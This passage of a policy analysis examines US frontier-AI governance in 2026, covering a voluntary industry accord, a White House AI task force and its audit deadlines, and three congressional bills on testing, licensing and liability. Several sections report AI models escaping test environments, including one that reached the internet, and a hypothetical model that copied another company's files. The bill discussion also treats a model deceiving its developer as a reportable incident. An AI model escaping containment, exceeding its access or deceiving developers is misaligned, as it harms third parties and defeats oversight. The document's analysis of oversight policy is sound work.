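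His point about complexity has some merit, since CAISI has a small staff and an inspector without the right expertise could easily miss a serious flaw. But CAISI, the NSA and Britain's AI Security Institute do examine frontier models, and OpenAI fixed two flaws that CAISI found. If outsiders couldn't understand the models, the accord's external auditors would also be of little use.

The accord drew cautious praise from some people who usually distrust regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg called it "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs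 Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The White House had tried voluntary commitments before. In July 2023 President Biden announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had made promises on AI safety. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented these as a critical step toward responsible AI. According to the text HSToday reproduced, the companies promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, and publish information about their systems' capabilities and limits.

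Fifteen companies had joined by the end of that year, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The sixteen included Microsoft, Amazon and all the signatories of the 2026 accord except xAI.

The record of compliance is mixed. Melissa Heikkilä, who reviewed the first year for *MIT Technology Review* in July 2024, found better red-teaming and more use of watermarks, which mark content as made by AI, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a more systematic 2025 study by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, used a detailed scoring guide to rate all 16 companies on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17 percent,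 and 11 companies scored zero.

Those scores measure what companies had publicly disclosed. A company with excellent security would score zero on securing model weights if it never described its measures, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The low average therefore shows that outsiders often could not tell whether companies had kept their promises, which is a serious weakness in a system that relies on reputation. It doesn't prove that most companies broke those promises.

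The 2026 accord could easily repeat the problem. As Mascellino describes it, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and no provision requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. But the promises are more concrete than those made in 2023. It is fairly easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor or set up a board committee, and much harder to check whether it has invested enough in cybersecurity.

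Biden also treated the voluntary commitments he secured from AI companies as a first step. When he announced them, the White House was already developing an executive order and planned to pursue legislation. Three months later, Executive Order 14110 required the largest developers to give the government their red-team results. In September 2026, Trump still opposed federal legislation, so companies had less reason to expect a binding rule to replace their promises soon.

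### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on October 4 and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term, so he knows the company audit system that the accord resembles. His three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office.

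*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks among the other members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This gives it unusually direct access to the president. But none of its four leaders runs CAISI, the NSA or a weapons laboratory, so it will depend on other officials for technical judgements.

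The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. That started a 120-day period, ending around February 12, 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. By then the task force is due to finish a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

For help with the risks, it commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, gives its three subjects:

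- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and dual-use applications;
- model control and accountability.

Including model control is a notable change. Lutnick left loss of control out of CAISI's priorities in 2025, and the review under Executive Order 14409 focuses on hacking. The escapes made the subject difficult to ignore. Biosecurity also gets some attention that NSPM-11 did not publicly give it. Nuclear weapons are not listed, though a broad reading of "dual-use applications" could include them.

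The council's involvement also makes the work somewhat more open, because advisory committees normally have to hold public meetings and the council usually publishes its reports. But its members often come from the technology industry, so readers will need to know who wrote the study and whether those authors have a financial interest in the companies.

At least two parts of the task force's work directly concern developers. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. According to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan, participants in the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

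A reporting system needs clear rules on matters such as how quickly a company must report and whether it must report an agent that reached the internet but did no damage. Reports of near misses like this are often the most useful because they reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt, but near misses are also the easiest incidents for a company to keep quiet about.

Putting Michael in charge makes it harder to get candid answers from AI companies. He wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic, whose lawyers might reasonably worry about how the Pentagon would use an honest report of a failure. Other companies that sell to the military could have the same concern.

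Aviation has a well-tested system for reporting mistakes. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report theirs to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details and shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots promptly report. An AI version would need changes, since there are so few frontier developers that readers could identify a report's source even without a name. It would still make sense to send the reports to an agency that does not buy from the companies or run operations with their models. CAISI is an obvious candidate if it gets more staff.

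### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on December 3 members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the commitments that the White House published on X that evening. The last column of the table below lists what the published terms leave open.

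| Deadline | What each company will do | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a test or a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When all the controls must be working |
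| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Who decides whether the standards are high enough |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether anyone outside the company will see its findings |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a statement that the controls should monitor the alignment of models "around critical areas". The statement doesn't define those areas. They may be the cyber, biological and chemical risks in the September accord, but a company could read the phrase more narrowly. For example, one developer might monitor only agents with hacking tools while another monitors every agent that can run code, and both could say they cover the critical areas.

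The deadlines are also in an odd order. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may start without knowing what to measure the company against. The board committee could meet on the day the standards take effect, when there would be almost no compliance to review. All five deadlines fall before the task force's report, which will come too late to influence the first standards.

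Short deadlines do make it difficult for a company to spend a year discussing methods, and an early audit can expose problems even if its scope is rough. The task force could fix much of the sequence by setting a date in mid-2027 for the first full audits.

### What an audit can establish

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Developers could meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. One could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the worst risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and independent checks on the auditors' work. Her firm sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from such rules, but the objection is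 sound.

She also points out that the work needs two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how a model might attack a network, and professional auditors know how to test a company's procedures and evidence. Few people are good at both. One recent attempt to combine the two adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents to SOC 2, a common audit of how service companies protect data. Quarterly tests improve on a single inspection, but a developer can release several models in a year.

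Even a competent auditor can miss rare failures. Suppose that a developer accidentally leaves one in every hundred agent tests connected to the internet. If the auditor examines 25 tests at random, the chance that all of them look fine is:

0.99^25 ≈ 0.78

The auditor would miss the problem more than three-quarters of the time, and would need to examine about 300 tests for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one open connection. An automatic check on every test would work far better, and the auditor could then focus on whether that check is reliable. This requires access to the company's logs and systems, which the published commitments do not guarantee.

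An audit of controls is also narrower than the public may expect. It can confirm that a company follows its own procedures, but the company can pass and still have an accident if those procedures are too weak for a model that is much better at hacking than the last one. Desai warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Each company currently writes its own minimum standards, and these matter at least as much as the auditors.

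Bills in Congress would make independent audits mandatory. Under the accord, a company that dislikes an auditor's conclusions can replace the auditor, and the task force has no formal power to object.

### Intelligence officials in charge of AI policy

Clayton's main advantage is access to secrets, since he can combine what the intelligence agencies know. If a foreign service were trying to steal model weights from one developer, he could arrange to warn the others. Companies can also tell him about discoveries that would be dangerous to publish, such as some of the recent cryptography findings, which came up at the December 3 meeting.

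He can also get powerful people to attend. The task force obtained dates from six fierce competitors 65 days after they signed the accord. CAISI, which has struggled to keep a director, probably could not have done that. But the members' seniority probably helped more than the intelligence connection. A task force under the vice president or the Commerce Secretary might have got the same dates.

The first disadvantage is limited legal power. The Director of National Intelligence can't issue rules that bind private companies, and the task force can't fine a developer that misses a deadline. Its leaders have told companies what they will not tolerate but haven't named a penalty, though companies can guess at some possibilities from the Pentagon's designation and the export-control letter. Such a threat may well produce compliance, but developers can't know which failures would be punished or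 how severely. Ferguson's FTC does have enforcement powers, so his presence gives the group a more ordinary legal route in cases of deception.

Secrecy is a larger problem for an intelligence agency than for a civilian regulator, because intelligence officials routinely classify information and the law gives them wide scope to withhold material about their sources and methods. The task force has so far been more open than the officials who refused to publish the framework for reviewing new models, since the White House published the December deadlines on the day of the meeting. Incident reports will be a harder test of that openness, because a hospital whose records an AI agent has entered needs to know what happened, and other developers need to know how the agent got out.

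Incident reports may also contain users' conversations. American intelligence agencies face restrictions on collecting information about Americans, so a system that gives them private chats from AI companies would need clear limits on what they may keep.

People outside government and the industry have little formal say. Trump promised that the task force would consult consumers, public-interest groups and religious organizations, but all its named members are current officials except Sacks, who is a former one. Consultation can be useful even if those consulted have no vote, but it would be more convincing if the task force published the submissions it received and explained which ones had changed its February report.

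## Bills in Congress: mandatory testing, licensing and a permanent regulator

In December 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would meet audit deadlines, but Congress has not made those deadlines legally binding. No federal law requires a developer to test a frontier model, hire an auditor, report an escaped agent or get permission for a release. Between November 19 and December 3, 2026, lawmakers published three proposals that would change this to varying degrees.

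### What Congress has enacted

Most of what Congress has passed on advanced AI is in the defence authorization acts, which set policy for the Pentagon. Lawmakers often attach other measures to these acts because Congress passes one every year. The act for fiscal year 2021 told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The act signed in December 2024 declared that AI should not weaken the principle that people carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

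The act signed in December 2025 has more on frontier models. Congress told the Pentagon to create a department-wide system for assessing the models it uses, set security requirements for contractors that supply AI, and keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. It also ordered a steering committee, due by April 2026, to study how the military should prepare for much more advanced AI, including AGI.

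The NIST framework is voluntary, and the other provisions concern the government's own use of AI. A developer with no Pentagon contracts can ignore all of them, and none gives an agency the right to examine a commercial model before release.

Congress has not put CAISI into law either. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do so (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre or change its purpose, but it would not by itself make companies cooperate.

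### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the White House framework

In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced a bill that would make testing mandatory but leave the design of permanent regulation for later. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme for testing systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including model weights. They could not deploy a system commercially until it met the bill's criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

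Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) puts the fine for refusing at $1 million a day or more. Anthropic spent more than $100 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the ban on deployment would worry a large developer much more than the minimum fine.

The department would test for dangers such as self-replication, scheming and automated AI development, then use the results to write a plan for Congress. Under the Senate text of the bill, the plan would include recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. Collecting evidence before writing detailed rules is sensible, but it works only if the programme starts early. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee on September 29, 2025, and has not passed it.

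The White House's March 2026 framework instead asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to rely on existing agencies rather than create a new body to write rules for AI. Its recommendations on frontier models were modest. The Congressional Research Service quotes one that calls for plans to "mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry.

### The Great American AI Act and the first FRONTIER Act

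Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill to override state laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her. On June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, they released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

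The draft relied on published safety frameworks and on independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check developers' work. According to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), CAISI would run the system with an authorised budget of $100 million a year, and state attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal Attorney General. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan called Trump's voluntary review an important step but wrote that many people were asking whether the law could keep up.

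Few observers expected the draft to pass. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Safety groups disliked the draft because it would override some state laws for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it too weak to justify overriding state laws.

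In July the sponsors introduced a revised version, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the developer's size. The bill used the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. Based on Kaplan's figures, that threshold would probably have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, unless the regulator could lower it.

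The July bill's incident rules were stronger than the June draft's. The draft did not count a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill counted such deception, except in tests designed to provoke it. It also counted unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control, even if nobody was harmed. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* concludes that any escape from a test environment would therefore require a federal report.

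OpenAI's model had broken out of its test environment that same week. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the breakout as a reason to act. The bill would have required OpenAI to report the breakout, but it included no power to prevent a model's release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill left release decisions to developers, gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, and overrode state laws immediately with no end date.

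### Other proposals from the summer and autumn

A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Like the June export-control letter, such an order would do little about a model that people have already downloaded.

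In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the most drastic measure, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban goes further than Gladstone's 2024 plan, which would have let a licensing agency relax its limits as evidence of safety grew.

Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that month. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also override state AI laws.

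Anthropic circulated its own bill, which leaked in October. It would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control (The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026)). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. That could happen if a narrow new power replaced the broad powers officials now claim, such as the one behind the June export-control letter. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to change the draft.

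### The three proposals of December 2026

On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

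All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table mainly follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues. A dash means they mention no such provision.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
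| Models covered | Frontier models; the July version used 10^26 operations | Advanced AI models | Frontier models, including those a company uses only internally |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes; every covered model needs approval before release | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary, who also gets emergency powers |
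| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Approval is a condition of release | Models must meet standards the government sets |
| Liability | — | — | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| Limits on the pace of capability growth or automated research | — | — | CAISI can set limits and require human oversight |
| Dates of effect | — | — | Emergency powers almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |
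| Funding and staff | The June draft behind the original bill authorised $100 million a year for CAISI | — | — |
| State law | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand |

The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, since developers would have to wait for approval before selling a model. Under the other two bills, a model could go on sale unless officials intervened, though the SAFE AI Act would also require it to meet federal standards. The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff, because a backlog would delay safe models under the MONITOR Act but let dangerous ones through under the other two bills.

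Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of AI development. It would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs such as computing power. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A milder bill, described by the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, would only have CAISI monitor how well AI systems develop their successors.

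Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, but they would leak. Suppose CAISI let a developer double its training compute each year, while better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third. The developer's effective compute would still grow by:

2 × 3 = 6 times a year

CAISI could tighten the limit, but to hold effective growth to a factor of two, it would have to make the developer cut its actual compute by a third every year. Limits on capabilities avoid this problem, but companies and officials would have to agree on how to measure capability. OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about whether how well a model predicts text is a good measure.

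### One release under each proposal

In a hypothetical case, all three are fully in force and a developer has just finished Osprey, a model that is excellent at AI research. The developer wants its researchers to start using Osprey in March and its customers to start in June. During a test in February, Osprey reached the internet and copied another company's files.

- **FRONTIER Act:** The developer reports the escape within 72 hours, if the revised bill keeps the July rule. An independent verification organization examines the developer's safety work. Osprey doesn't have to meet a federal standard, so the developer can sell it in June unless officials decide it is dangerous enough to block.
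- **MONITOR Act:** An independent verification organization evaluates Osprey, and the regulator decides whether to approve it. If the regulator has not approved it by June, customers have to wait. The licence is for release, so the developer's own researchers could probably start using Osprey in March.
- **SAFE AI Act:** Government evaluators inside the company test Osprey before anyone there puts it to work in March. It has to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it. CAISI can require people to supervise the research Osprey does. The company whose files Osprey copied might be able to make the developer pay for the damage.

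The escape happened before either date, as the real ones did in the summer of 2026. Neither a licence for release nor a test before internal use would have prevented it, because it happened during testing. Rules on the security of test environments would help more. The SAFE AI Act's liability provision might also help, since it would give developers a financial reason to check their network connections before each test.

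### The fight over state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Many AI companies and Republicans want Congress to replace such laws with a single national standard. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That November, Republican leaders looked for another way to block enforcement of these laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They failed to get such a measure into the defence authorization act, and Trump signed his executive order on December 11.

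Trump could not cancel state AI laws by himself. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but an executive order is neither, and no statute gave him the power to displace those laws. Instead, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws. He also told agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states with such laws, including some broadband money, and asked his advisers to draft legislation, which led to the March 2026 framework.

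To win a lawsuit, the task force would have to show that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. It might argue that California is regulating business in other states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Withholding grants is also legally risky, since Congress controls federal spending and agencies generally can't add their own conditions to it.

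Supporters of preemption have a reasonable practical argument, because a developer builds one model for the whole country and contradictory state rules about training it would be a serious problem. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* presents the June draft as an answer to a growing patchwork of state laws, and notes that the draft largely left states in charge of how people use AI.

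The existing state laws on frontier AI conflict little, however. California requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, so a developer that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The extra paperwork costs little compared with training a frontier model. The case for preemption would be much stronger if states began to set their own technical standards.

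Opponents of preemption argue that Congress might replace working state laws with something weaker. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state legislation. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could displace all three states' frontier laws.

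The December proposals drop the idea. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as calling the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy wants to leave room for her own state, Utah. Federal law could still override a state law that directly conflicts with it. For example, if a state ordered developers to publish test results that a federal statute required them to keep secret, the federal rule would apply.

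Dropping preemption also removes the main thing the industry's supporters stood to gain from a federal law. Obernolte co-led the July version of the FRONTIER Act but has not formally joined the new one, though Trahan is still talking to him.

### Arguments for a statute

The strongest reason for a statute is that it could bind developers that don't want to cooperate, whereas Executive Order 14409 and the September accord both depend on consent. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praises the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wants a law requiring them at all such companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding standards set by the government and for mandatory, independent audits.

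A statute would also give the president much stronger legal authority to require testing. Under Justice Jackson's framework, presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, and the major questions doctrine would not be an obstacle if Congress granted the power clearly.

A statute could also give developers legal protection. It could require officials to state their evidence, which the June export-control letter did not do, and could set a deadline and allow an appeal. Libertarians who fear licensing might reply that officials would block models more often, and that a president could use the power against a disfavoured company. That is a real danger, especially since the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon on Anthropic. But officials have already restricted models without a licensing law, so a narrow power with a right of appeal might be an improvement.

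Statutes last longer than executive orders because repealing a law takes another act of Congress. Biden's reporting rule, for example, did not survive his presidency. A hostile president could still weaken a regulator created by statute by leaving its top job vacant or appointing someone unwilling to use its powers, so its durability would depend partly on staff and funding.

Only Congress can supply the money. At $250,000 per employee, the $100 million in the June draft would pay for 300 people and leave $25 million for computing, which would greatly increase CAISI's capacity. But an authorization only sets the amount Congress may later provide, and the appropriations committees could give CAISI much less.

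A mandatory testing law could be close to worthless if the agency doing the testing has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block their release, and developers can go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. Developers recently released six models in three months, or about 24 a year. If CAISI had two teams and each evaluation took six weeks, it could evaluate about 17 models a year. The other seven could be released without a completed evaluation.

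### Arguments against, and replies

Legislation moves more slowly than AI. If the SAFE AI Act became law in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. The rules that follow a statute can take even longer. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

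Lawmakers can reduce the delay by putting definitions in the statute and giving the regulator immediate temporary powers, as the SAFE AI Act does with emergency orders. Waiting for a better moment to legislate would not make the law take effect any sooner.

Congress could also make bad tests compulsory. Scientists don't yet have reliable methods for measuring some of the risks, particularly loss of control, and a fixed standard could push developers to train models to pass the tests. Congress therefore has good reason to keep test questions and score thresholds out of the statute and let the regulator update them. But the lack of reliable methods is a weak argument against compulsory access, since evaluators need to examine the newest models to develop better methods. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill allows for this by requiring tests first and asking for standards later.

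Opponents also fear that regulation will help China. A developer would lose a month of sales during a 30-day review but could keep working on its next model. The SAFE AI Act could slow development more because its tests apply before internal use, and leading companies now use their newest models to build better ones. Strict limits on automated research could slow American companies while Chinese ones continued. Supporters could reply that the same research may produce a system nobody can control, and that building it first would then be no advantage. Neither side can prove its case, but limits on research need much stronger justification than testing does.

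Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its own regulator, is a risk for all three proposals. Private verification organizations may go easy on developers if the developers choose and pay them. The Federal Aviation Administration used a similar arrangement when it let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The July FRONTIER Act tried to reduce the risk of capture by requiring the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether auditors were still independent.

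Government evaluators would not be paid by developers, but some might hope to work for developers later. Congress could limit such moves, although strict limits would make it harder to hire people whom AI companies also want. Randomly assigning private auditors and paying them from a common fund would also help keep evaluations independent, and would cost the government very little.

### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

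Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills not passed by then will expire, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

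Democratic control mostly helps with committees and votes in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need some Republican votes. The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three December proposals, but it has a small advantage because it is the only one with a sponsor from each party. Its one Republican sponsor is in the House, and it would need far more than one Republican vote in the Senate.

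President Trump would also have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto with two-thirds of both houses, which would be 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). About two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

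The president might accept a bill that established CAISI in statute, increased its funding, required incident reports and made the accord's audits compulsory. The six companies have agreed in principle that such measures might eventually become law. The president would find it much harder to sign a bill that imposed licensing or limited automated research, and would probably want preemption of state laws in return for either.

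Supporters could also attach a narrower measure to the next defence authorization act, which is difficult for a president to reject. Trump vetoed the fiscal year 2021 act over disputes unrelated to its AI provisions, but Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021. That act required NIST to write its AI risk framework.
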